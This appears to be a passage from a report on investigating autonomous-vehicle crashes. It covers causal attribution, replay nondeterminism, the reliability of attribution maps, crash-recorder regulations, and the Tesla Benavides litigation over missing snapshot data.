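In another invented case, a car brakes at 4 metres per second squared for a pedestrian and a red light, and either alone would make it brake just as hard. If the investigator removes only the pedestrian or only the light, the car still brakes at the same rate, so neither appears to have mattered. If the investigator removes both, the car stops braking. So when removing a factor has no effect, this refutes an account that names it as a cause only if removing it also has no effect once the other possible causes are gone.

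This may be why OpenREAD's written reasoning, in *CausalDriveBench*, influenced its path only without the images.

The Shapley value, a measure of shared contribution from game theory, divides the effect between the causes. To calculate it, the investigator removes the causes in every possible order and averages, for each cause, the drop in braking when it is removed. Removing the pedestrian first changes nothing, and then removing the light ends all 4 units of braking. In the reverse order, removing the pedestrian ends all 4. Each cause therefore gets 2 of the 4 units.

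However, very different vehicles can produce the same shares:

| | Either is enough | Both are needed | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking with both present | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Braking with only one present | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Braking with neither present | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing only the pedestrian | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Pedestrian's Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The vehicle in the middle column would drive at a pedestrian whenever the light was green, yet it has the same Shapley values as a vehicle that brakes for either a pedestrian or a red light. Investigators should therefore report whether the vehicle brakes under each combination of pedestrian and light, as well as the Shapley values.

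Testing every combination of possible causes is easy with two but soon becomes impractical. A scene with 15 objects has 105 pairs and 32,768 possible combinations. Feng and colleagues avoid running them all by searching for the smallest set of changes that prevents the accident. If either the pedestrian or the light is enough to cause the braking, such a search can find both together, because both must be removed to prevent it. If both are needed, removing either one prevents the braking, so a search that returned only one answer would miss the other cause.

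Even a complete set of removals may not show which cause the car responded to. LAV's code checks the braking estimate first and uses a separate collision warning only if the estimate is below the threshold. Suppose a red light raises the estimate above the threshold while a pedestrian triggers only the collision warning. The code brakes because of the light and never uses the warning, but removing objects would show only that either one was enough to make the car brake. To determine which one did, an investigator needs the code and a log of the internal values.

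### Why a replay may not match

The modules of a driving system run in parallel, and the planner works from the latest message it has received from each other module. On a slower or busier computer, a message may arrive slightly late, so the planner uses an older one and produces a different path.

*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in Apollo. Apollo's planner always produces the same output from the same input, but a recording of the messages the modules published doesn't show which ones the planner had received. DeFT estimates which messages the planner used, favouring recent ones, then runs the planner on them to check whether it reproduces the recorded path.

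This weakens the argument that a message log contains everything that influenced the plan. It also means a mismatch can be useful evidence. In the invented case where a stalled link left the planner with an old list that omitted Molly, a replay using the latest list would brake where the vehicle had not, and that difference would lead engineers to the link.

A replay can also go wrong if the system's memory is missing, because a tracker uses an object's earlier positions and a planner may build on its previous plan. Huai and colleagues run their planner tests in sequence to restore this memory, but an investigator cannot do the same if the recording begins too late. Replaying a model that samples its output at random, as Alpamayo-R1 does, also requires the original random seed.

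The company may have updated the software since the crash. If it has not kept the old version, retraining may not recreate it. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that training a model again on the same data can give different results.

A recording stays the same when the software makes a different decision. Suppose the altered software starts braking at 4 metres per second squared one second earlier than the vehicle did. After that second, the vehicle should be 2 metres behind its recorded position, but the recorded images still show the street from the old position, and the driver behind has not responded to the earlier braking. The replay is therefore reliable only up to the first changed decision. To find out whether the vehicle would have avoided the collision, investigators need a simulator that redraws the scene and lets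 other road users react, and errors in the simulator will affect the result.

### How often replays and simulations disagree

Several research groups have measured how often repeated runs differ. Huai and colleagues repeated simulated Apollo drives both by replaying recorded messages through the planner and by rerunning the whole scenario. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran each scenario ten times in two simulators, CARLA and MetaDrive, without changing the scenario or the driving software. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports an older figure, from a study that discarded tests with inconsistent results.

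| Source | Repeated run | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Huai and colleagues | recorded messages through the planner | 2.8% of planned paths not identical |
| Huai and colleagues | whole scenario | 99.5% of planned paths not identical |
| Huai and colleagues | 658 scenarios that had ended in a collision | 9.1% to 14.3% without the collision in any one rerun, 28.4% without it in at least one of nine |
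| Osikowicz and colleagues | 220 scenarios in CARLA | 43.6% with varying outcomes |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | 1,000 scenarios in MetaDrive | 0.3% with varying outcomes |
| *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* | simulated driving tests | 1% to 5% with varying outcomes |

Requiring identical paths is very strict. Even if the combined distance between two paths may be up to 0.1 metres, replaying the messages reproduces 98.9% of paths, while running the scenario again reproduces 22.7%, so replaying the messages is the better method when a claim concerns only the planner. This kind of replay does not run perception again, however, so it could not have explained why Uber's software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg.

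The CARLA figure counts any change in the number of violations, such as one collision in some runs and two in others. Some differences were serious. In one scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes sped ahead and cut in, causing a severe collision that ended the drive. In another run of the same scenario, the car was still behind at that point, the collision was milder, and the tested vehicle completed the route. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that tiny differences in the neighbouring car's path had grown. They list parallel tasks, rounding errors and dependence on real clock time as likely sources of variation. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the runs already differed within the first three observations, so better control over how a scenario starts might prevent much of the variation.

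Collisions with pedestrians varied much less (an average standard deviation of 0.01 per scenario) than collisions with vehicles (0.32). This is somewhat reassuring for a case like Molly's, but the pedestrian figure may be low only because the software rarely hit a pedestrian in any run.

If a collision happens only in some runs, the investigator has to ask whether the named factor makes it more likely. In one of Huai and colleagues' scenarios, the car avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs. If the true collision rate is 20%, a change that does nothing will still produce 14 collision-free runs in a row about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04). An investigator would therefore want at least 14 such runs before concluding that a change had helped. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports an average of about 13 minutes per CARLA scenario. At that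 speed, 14 runs take about three hours, and each control change needs its own set of runs.

The choice of simulator matters too. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows one lane-keeping model taking quite different paths along the same road in three simulators. If a change prevents a crash in only one simulator, the result may depend on how that simulator works. All these figures come from simulated driving, so they don't show how accurately a company could replay a real robotaxi's crash.

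### Convincing accounts that are false

An account can fit everything an observer sees and still name the wrong cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying people, using images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on as soon as the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on.

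Training would not correct this, as a hypothetical example shows. If a driver brakes for three seconds and the camera takes 20 frames a second, the light might be on in 59 of the 60 braking frames. The rule "brake when the light is on" is then wrong in only one frame, the one where braking has to begin. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes this structure as a hidden common cause. A hazard on the road leads to both the driver's braking and the light, so the two appear together in the recordings.

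If a safety driver started braking and the network continued only because the brake indicator light was on in its camera images, an onlooker would naturally but wrongly say that the car was braking for the pedestrian ahead. An investigator could expose the mistake by editing the images to turn off the light, leaving the pedestrian in place, and checking whether the network still brakes.

The brake light example is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also ran experiments with simple control tasks and video games. They gave some networks the previous action as an extra input. These networks either needed many more demonstrations to match the networks without it or never matched them. In Pong, the extra input made the network better at predicting an expert's recorded moves but worse at playing.

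De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V as strong evidence of causal confusion. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not, but it covered 145 units of distance compared with 269 and needed an average of 2.9 interventions compared with 1.3. It also averaged more collisions, 6.5 compared with 3.4, though these results varied so much that the difference is uncertain. The experiment shows that the past positions made the driving worse, but nobody altered them during a drive to check whether the network was relying on them in the wrong way.

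Later researchers found a related fault in driving networks, which *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calls the inertia problem. The network tends to keep a stopped car stopped because, in the training recordings, a car stopped in one frame is usually stopped in the next. Recent planners can also depend heavily on the route and past motion, as Gagvani and colleagues' planner does. This dependence may be harmless, but it gives investigators a reason to test past motion as an alternative cause. If a car was already slowing when a light turned red, they should replay the scene with the same images but a steady past speed.

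An attribution map that merely traces outlines can also mislead, because people, vehicles and kerbs have strong outlines and the map will seem to highlight sensible things. Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, warns that attribution maps are not always faithful and cites *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018). That paper's check replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers and draws the map again. This erases what the network has learned, so the map should change a great deal, but with some methods it barely changed. The tests used image classifiers, but an investigator can run the same check on a vehicle's own network. If the map changes as it should, it depends on what the network learned, but it may still rank the causes wrongly.

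Fidelity metrics are meant to test the ranking. In a 2024 comparison, Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, covered the parts of an image that each method rated most important and measured how much the network's output changed. Their three networks predicted whether the car could accelerate, steer left or steer right. For a covered share *a* of the image, they calculated

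*g*(*a*) = average over all images of F1(*f*(covered image), *f*(original image)),

where *f* is the network's prediction and the F1 score is 1 if the two predictions agree. The fidelity score is the area under *g* for values of *a* from 1% to 60%. A low score is good, because it means that the predictions changed quickly as the researchers covered the parts rated important. A score of about 60 would mean that covering them had changed nothing. Five licensed drivers also rated how convincing the maps were, from 1 to 5. In the table, the fidelity score comes first and the drivers' rating second.

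| Method | LRCN-18 network | LRCN-50 network | 3D-CNN network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering whole objects | 30.9 / 4.20 | 40.0 / 3.52 | 33.4 / 3.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.0 / 3.31 | 42.2 / 2.74 | 39.0 / 3.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.1 / 3.25 | 47.3 / 2.91 | 38.6 / 3.20 |
| Plain gradients | 44.3 / 3.43 | 46.4 / 2.99 | 39.4 / 3.24 |

The last three methods all colour individual pixels, but they mark different pixels as important. Integrated gradients had the best fidelity of the three on two networks and Grad-CAM had the best on the third, so an investigator cannot choose a method based on results from another company's network. The drivers found plain gradients the most convincing of the three on every network, although that method had the worst fidelity on two networks and the second worst on the third. This is weak evidence that how convincing a map looks is a poor guide to its accuracy,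 because there were only five raters and the differences were small.

The method that covers whole objects scored highest on every network, but the test favoured it because the method and the fidelity metric work in almost exactly the same way, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Both cover objects and measure how much the output changes. Covering parts of an image also creates a scene unlike any in the training data. In one of their examples, the masks hide 23% of the pixels, and a network might change its prediction because the image looks so unusual. Covering randomly chosen areas of the same size would be a useful control, but the published scores do not include one.

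More realistic edits reduce this problem. Zablocki describes GIFT, which starts from edited street scenes that reverse a network's prediction. One model describes what changed in each scene, and a language model then proposes general causes. For a network that predicted whether a car could turn right, there were 13 candidate causes, including dense traffic, a wet road and a bright dashboard. GIFT then adds or removes a candidate in the images and measures how often the prediction changes. On a scale where 100 is a perfect effect, three candidates scored 51, 45 and 27, while others did not correlate with the prediction.

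The network's flaw was that obstacles on both sides of the road affected its prediction about turning right. None of the 20 people who worked without explanations found it. The detection rate was 65% with edited images alone and 100% with GIFT's tested explanations. These results are encouraging, but they concern a single known flaw, and Zablocki helped develop the method. GIFT also describes how a network behaves across many scenes, so an investigator would still have to test the cause in the crash scene itself.

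### What each view can claim after the test

Logged internal states support the strongest claims about the planner in a modular system. Investigators can reproduce most of its paths exactly, then change one entry in the object list and see whether the plan changes. This can establish why the planner chose a path, but not why perception produced that list. Uber's simulation after the Tempe crash changed several rules at once, so it does not establish why the planner chose its path.

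An outside record cannot show what in the software caused the action, but it can show that an account is wrong if the account relies on a false claim about the street, such as that a pedestrian was in view when a van was hiding her. It also provides measured positions for rebuilding the scene in a simulator, so the test does not depend entirely on the vehicle's own estimates.

Removing an object or editing activations is part of the replay-and-change test. The test can support a claim about a single decision, even when the vehicle has no object list, if it has a matching replay, enough repeated runs and suitable controls. The removals in Alpamayo 1 did not meet these conditions. Attribution maps and probes can suggest causes to test, but investigators should not report them as findings on their own.

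The reasons a system states are also only candidate causes, unless its design makes the decision depend on them. CW-Net's main version makes the decision depend on its concept numbers, but the names given to those numbers still need checking. Alpamayo's design does not make the decision depend on the written reasoning.

Judging a vehicle's conduct does not require identifying what caused its decision, so the judgement can stand even if every explanation of the decision fails. But comparing the vehicle with a reference driver relies on a simulation of something that did not happen, which also needs checking. Before relying on Waymo's comparison for the Santa Monica crash, investigators should check that the same simulator reproduces the robotaxi's own speed at impact.

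## Are the necessary records kept, and who can read them?

Investigators can replay a decision or check an object list only if someone has kept the data. In the Tempe and San Francisco crashes, they had much of what they needed because Uber and Cruise saved it and handed it over. The recorders required by most laws store far less data.

### Recorders of speed and control

The event data recorder, the crash recorder in ordinary cars, keeps a few seconds of speed, throttle and braking data, along with seat-belt use and airbag timing. The long-standing US federal rule, Part 563, covers only vehicles whose makers choose to fit a recorder. It requires five seconds of speed and braking data before the crash, at two readings per second. In December 2024, NHTSA increased this to 20 seconds at ten readings per second for future vehicles.

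The recorder may save nothing when a car hits a pedestrian. Under Part 563, the trigger is a change in speed of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or an airbag deployment. Suppose a 2,000-kilogram vehicle hits Molly, who weighs 30 kilograms, at 10 metres per second. The impact slows the vehicle by about 0.5 km/h. Braking at 8 metres per second squared slows it by another 4.3 km/h in 150 milliseconds. The total is under 5 km/h, which is below the 8 km/h threshold.

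A working group is revising the UN's own rules for these recorders. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that in mid-2026 governments and industry still disagreed about how often the recorders should take readings.

An event data recorder stores no images or object list, so investigators can't make any of the three comparisons from it alone. They can use it to confirm what the vehicle did, as they used Volvo's control modules in the Tempe inquiry.

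A second kind of recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), mainly shows whether the driver or the system was in control. UN Regulation 157 requires one in cars with automated lane keeping, where a driver must be ready to take over. The recorder logs when the system switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or developed a serious fault.

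The UN group responsible for these recorders had a more ambitious purpose. *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021), a presentation by the group's co-chair, describes data that investigators could use "to establish the cause of any crash". A list of mode changes cannot establish the cause. In Tempe, it would have shown that Uber's system was engaged until the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, but not the changing classifications.

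### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The forum is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) but has members well beyond Europe. One of the two texts it adopted, Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. The other, a global technical regulation, is a model for national rules, including those of countries outside that arrangement, such as the United States and China.

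Regulation 185 cannot take effect before late January 2027. The UN Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless countries block it within six months, according to the notice sent to member countries (United Nations, 2026).

According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles. It relies more on the company's safety case and on monitoring vehicles in service than on tests with a fixed pass mark. This makes the recorder more important, because regulators will learn about many faults only after the vehicles are on the road.

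The largest change is the addition of visual images. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), an April correction to the draft, requires them from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. A May proposal for the global technical regulation, also titled *ADS* (2026), specifies the same interval, and the forum's working party adopted a revised version of the proposal that month.

This interval would cover most of what mattered in the earlier crashes. Uber's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. In San Francisco, the pedestrian's legs were in the left camera's view from 1.8 to 8.8 seconds after the robotaxi hit her, so a recorder triggered by that impact would have kept about five of those seven seconds. The timing of the interval matters as much as its length. The video the Cruise vehicle transmitted that night was also 14 seconds long, but it ended before the dragging began.

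To compare the images with the world model, an investigator also needs the object list. UNECE's *DSSAD* (2026) contains a February 2026 proposal by the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom for wording on "detected objects" and the precision of recorded data. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists further changes to the recording specifications before the June vote.

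The precision of the recorded data can decide whether they are useful. If a recorder rounded positions to the nearest metre, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second would appear to stand still for 0.7 seconds and then jump. An investigator could not tell whether the software had measured her movement properly.

Depending on its trigger, the recorder could miss the worst failures, including the near misses that engineers most need to see. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists proposals from December 2025 for a trigger based on time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If Molly stands 15 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds. With a threshold of 2 seconds, the recorder would save the event even if the vehicle missed her. But if the calculation uses the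 vehicle's own object list and perception has merged her with a parked van, the list contains no pedestrian to calculate from, and the recorder would not save the near miss.

A recorder triggered by a collision or a short time to collision could also fail to record a school-bus violation, because a robotaxi can illegally pass a stopped bus without hitting anything or coming close to anyone.

The fields may still change. The same project page lists British proposals on how long data should last and a European Commission proposal on access to it. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a January 2026 Japanese proposal for a second phase of data elements, and comments from carmakers and suppliers on the recording interval. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) advised the British government on what the recorder should hold. The forum had already endorsed general guidance in June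 2025, in UNECE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025).

### European, American and Chinese rules

The European Union supported the UN texts. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains that a UN regulation that has entered into force becomes part of EU law once it is published in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, the EU has separate approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The preamble to those rules, on EUR-Lex, leaves systems that still need a driver under UN Regulation 157, which requires a log of mode changes.

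The strongest U.S. rule on sensor data is in California's Vehicle Code, which requires an autonomous vehicle to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in read-only form, and requires the data to be preserved for three years. That would help an investigator compare the street with the sensor record, and Uber's classifications in Tempe would have been much easier to study if independent investigators had held such data. But the minimum covers only the time before the collision, so in the Cruise crash it would include the whole approach and leave out the dragging.

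China has had a mandatory national standard for automated-driving recorders, GB 44497-2024, since January 2026. China's representative told the UN working party that the country was preparing a national regulation based on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. If the regulation keeps the draft's image requirement, investigators there will be able to compare the street with the camera record, but people outside the government and the manufacturer may not be able to.

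### Proposals that go further

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots and autonomous systems. Like a flight recorder, it would continuously save sensor data and relevant internal states. An investigator who also had an outside record could make all three comparisons.

The relevant internal states are fairly clear in a modular system but much harder to define in an end-to-end policy. Saving every activation would take a great deal of storage and may not be necessary. If the recorder keeps the exact sensor input, the network's memory from earlier frames and any random seed, an investigator with the same network can recalculate the activations.

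Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues later published a draft open standard for the ethical black box, but it was for social robots. The idea did influence British policy on vehicles. The UK government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) cites it and recommends that explanations be possible for near misses and other notifiable events as well as collisions.

That report, by the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, drew on interviews with 32 experts. It recommends that companies design vehicles so that the key decisions leading up to such an event can be explained well enough to find and correct the causes of undesirable behaviour. Collision investigators and the regulator should receive the explanation, as should other parties with a legitimate need agreed in advance by the company and the authorities.

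The recommendation does not prescribe a method, so a company could use logs or replay them in a simulator. This flexibility is sensible while the research is unsettled, but it leaves the company under investigation to produce the explanation. Another recommendation, that companies give investigators reasonable access to all relevant proprietary information, partly addresses this problem.

The report also acknowledges that it may be impossible to know for certain why an image-recognition system put a person in a particular category. If so, a vehicle with the same weakness as Uber's could fail to meet the recommendation at the first step of the explanation, even if its developer had logged everything.

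The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to determine blame or liability. The Act leaves most technical requirements to later regulations and does not itself require that a vehicle's decisions can be explained. The recommendation has influenced the debate but has not become a general legal duty.

The ITU protocol, developed alongside the Molly survey, also has an uncertain future. In September 2022, ITU presented it to the UN working party on automated vehicles under "any other business", along with three projects that monitored vehicles at existing sites and checked whether they complied with the survey's results. Two years later, ITU still listed the protocol as under study, while UN negotiators were drafting separate recorder rules.

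| Record | Street and sensor record | Sensor record and world model | World model and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | no | no | gives speed and braking only |
| Mode log under Regulation 157 | no | no | gives who was in control only |
| Images in the new UN rules | yes, for the cameras | only with an object list | only with an object list |
| California's 30 seconds of sensor data | yes, up to the collision | only with an object list | only with an object list |
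| ITU protocol | no | no | partly, since it has objects and speed but no predicted paths |
| Ethical black box | yes | yes | yes |

The first comparison also needs an outside record.

### The missing data in the Benavides case

A lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash shows what can happen when a manufacturer has better records than any of these rules require. The car was using driver assistance, which left the human driver responsible, rather than an automated driving system. But its computer still detected objects and planned a path, and the same dispute over records could easily arise with a robotaxi.

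On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally assembles a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. According to Electrek (2025), which drew on the trial transcript, the snapshot includes sensor video, event-recorder data and messages from the car's internal network. Tesla can turn a snapshot into an "augmented video" that shows what the car detected and what its software was planning.

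The plaintiffs began asking for the data in May 2023. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla found video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs, but said it could not find the snapshot. It had searched under the ID numbers of the car's computer and the trip, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

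In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then acknowledged that it had held the data from the beginning.

Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car had marked its own copy of the data for deletion after uploading it, which was normal practice. An independent hacker known as greentheonly examined a forensic copy of the computer's storage and found the marked files within minutes. He had opposed Tesla's suggestion to switch on the computer to see what it held, because that could trigger automatic updates and overwrite the evidence.

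The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the data. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against the company without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proven. She refused because she was not persuaded that Tesla had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it. But she found that the company had negligently failed to locate the data in time, and she ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs related to recovering and testing the data. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy", and a Tesla engineer had testified that someone at the company probably took action to delete the copy on its servers.

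### What the snapshot showed

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (Bloom, US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) treats several facts as undisputed. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no warning of them and never applied its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before the collision, Autopilot aborted with a visual alert and gave no cause.

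In the augmented video, the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) away and a pedestrian about 116 feet (35 metres) away, and planned a path through the Tahoe. At 62 mph (27.7 metres per second), it would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needed 48 metres to stop. If it had begun braking half a second after detecting the vehicle, it would still have hit the Tahoe at about 28 mph.

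The plaintiffs also argued that the radar had picked up the Tahoe from over 350 feet (107 metres). After a half-second delay, stopping in that distance would have required braking at only about 4 metres per second squared. The 350-foot and 170-foot figures may differ because the first comes from the sensor record and the second from the world model. Radar also picks up echoes from signs and other stationary objects, so an echo alone does not show that the software had identified an obstacle. An investigator would need both records to find out when the software could have identified one.

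Tesla and the plaintiffs drew opposite conclusions from the same video. Tesla's lawyer said it showed that McGee had plenty of time to react. The detection distances only weakly support this, since 1.9 seconds is not long, but McGee acknowledged that he had a clear view of at least 1,000 feet, which the car would take 11 seconds to cover at that speed. The plaintiffs' lawyer emphasised that the car had not warned McGee that the road was ending.

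The snapshot did not settle why the car failed to brake. McGee had pressed the accelerator to exceed Autopilot's 45 mph limit, and about 66 seconds before the crash the car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also disabled automatic emergency braking. The plaintiffs' own expert had not concluded that emergency braking should have activated. An investigator could test the pedal's effect by replaying the sensor data through the 2019 software with the accelerator released and nothing else changed.

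### The verdict and its effect on access

On 1 August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible and told it to pay $243 million, according to *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that references to its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). Tesla also called the dispute over the data irrelevant. Judge Bloom rejected the request (Stempel, February 2026, *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*).

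The case then went to a federal appeals court, where the plaintiffs defended the verdict in September, according to Curley (2026) in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*. On 9 November, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was urging the court to vacate the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness. The appeal was still pending in mid-November.

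The plaintiffs had the snapshot at trial only because of the police department's copy. Nobody can tell from the verdict how much the missing data influenced the jury. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

### What a company's written report can show

Most crashes never lead to a lawsuit, and outsiders usually have only what the company has written. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving systems to NHTSA, which publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to keep parts confidential, including the narrative.

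Silva, Yasmin and Shoker (2026), in *CRASH*, used a language-model agent to analyse 2,168 of these incidents from 2021 to 2025. For each one, the agent combined the standard fields with the narrative, wrote a summary, named a primary cause and judged whether the automated vehicle had materially contributed. It attributed 64% of the incidents to failures of perception or planning. About half were rear-end collisions.

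The reports are good evidence for facts that more than one party could observe. They usually give the place, time, type of collision and vehicles involved, and a large collection can reveal patterns that a single case would not. The finding that about half of the incidents were rear-end collisions is probably reliable, although patterns in reported crashes may differ from those in all crashes.

The 64% figure is much less secure. If half the incidents were rear-end collisions and 64% were failures of perception or planning, at least 14% of all incidents, or about 300, must have been both. The automated vehicle may have hit the car in front in some of these, and another driver may have hit it while it was braking in others. The narrative "the vehicle was slowing when it was struck from behind" is true whether the software braked for a real pedestrian or for an object that did not exist. An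 investigator needs the sensor record and the object list to tell which happened.

Silva and colleagues checked the agent with five experts and report 86% accuracy in attributing system failures. If the experts judged from the same reports, this shows that the agent reads them much as an expert would, and both would be wrong wherever a report left out the decisive fact. Cruise's first federal reports left out the dragging, so nobody could have learned from them that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. A stronger check would use crashes whose internal logs investigators have since published, give the agent the company's first report on each, and compare its answers with the logs.

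### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

Developers have reason not to keep everything, because storing it all would be very expensive across thousands of vehicles. Suppose a vehicle has eight cameras, each producing ten frames a second, with two million pixels per frame and three bytes per pixel. Together they produce 480 megabytes a second, or nearly 14 terabytes in an eight-hour day, before compression and not counting lidar.

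Saving only the important moments takes much less storage. The 14 seconds in the UN draft would take 6.7 gigabytes uncompressed, about as much as a film. An object list with 100 entries of 100 bytes, saved ten times a second, would take under 3 gigabytes for the whole day. Storage cost is therefore a good reason not to keep every image, but it is a poor reason to discard object lists or the full sensor data around a crash.

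Compression reduces the cost further, and a person can still recognise Molly in a compressed video. But a network may give a different output when the pixels change slightly, so a replay needs the original images or lossless compression.

Privacy is a stronger objection, because the cameras record people who never agreed to it. British data-protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. The 2022 British report suggests making faces anonymous as soon as the vehicle captures them, before any further processing. If perception also works from the blurred images, a replay remains accurate, but the software can no longer detect whether a pedestrian is looking at the vehicle. If only the stored copy is blurred, the replay lacks information that the software had. Encrypting the original images and releasing them only for an investigation would avoid both problems,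 but it would mean keeping identifiable pictures for longer.

Companies also fear that detailed records would help their competitors. Planned paths, scores and thresholds reveal how a planner works, and a network's weights would let a competitor copy the network. Some records may also mislead readers who lack expert knowledge of the system, and a company may reasonably expect opposing lawyers to use them selectively. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but much weaker reasons to withhold the data from an investigator who must keep it confidential.

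The public seems to support access for investigators more than full publication, although most people want both. In a survey of 4,860 people cited in the British report, 92% agreed that all data must be available to investigators after a collision. Sixty-eight percent wanted companies to publish the details of how the AI systems work, while 12% preferred to let companies keep them private. Support might have been lower if the questions had mentioned costs or the privacy of bystanders.

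The British report suggests data intermediaries as a compromise. Its example is APROCONE, a platform on which aircraft companies including Airbus and Rolls-Royce share the minimum design information a partner needs while keeping control of their intellectual property. A similar arrangement could let an investigator run a replay on the company's network without receiving its weights. The investigator would have to choose the changes and controls, because the company could otherwise avoid the most revealing test.

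Restricting access to a car's computer also protects owners from thieves and makes evidence harder to tamper with. But if only the manufacturer can unlock the data, a court or a victim's family cannot check a statement that the data do not exist. In the Benavides case, they could check it only because the police had kept the computer for five years.

A company could prove that a record was unaltered without revealing its contents. When the vehicle saves a crash file, it could immediately send the regulator a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The regulator would then know that the file existed, and an investigator who later received the file could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it. If McGee's car had sent a hash, the regulator would have known in 2019 that there was a snapshot to look for.
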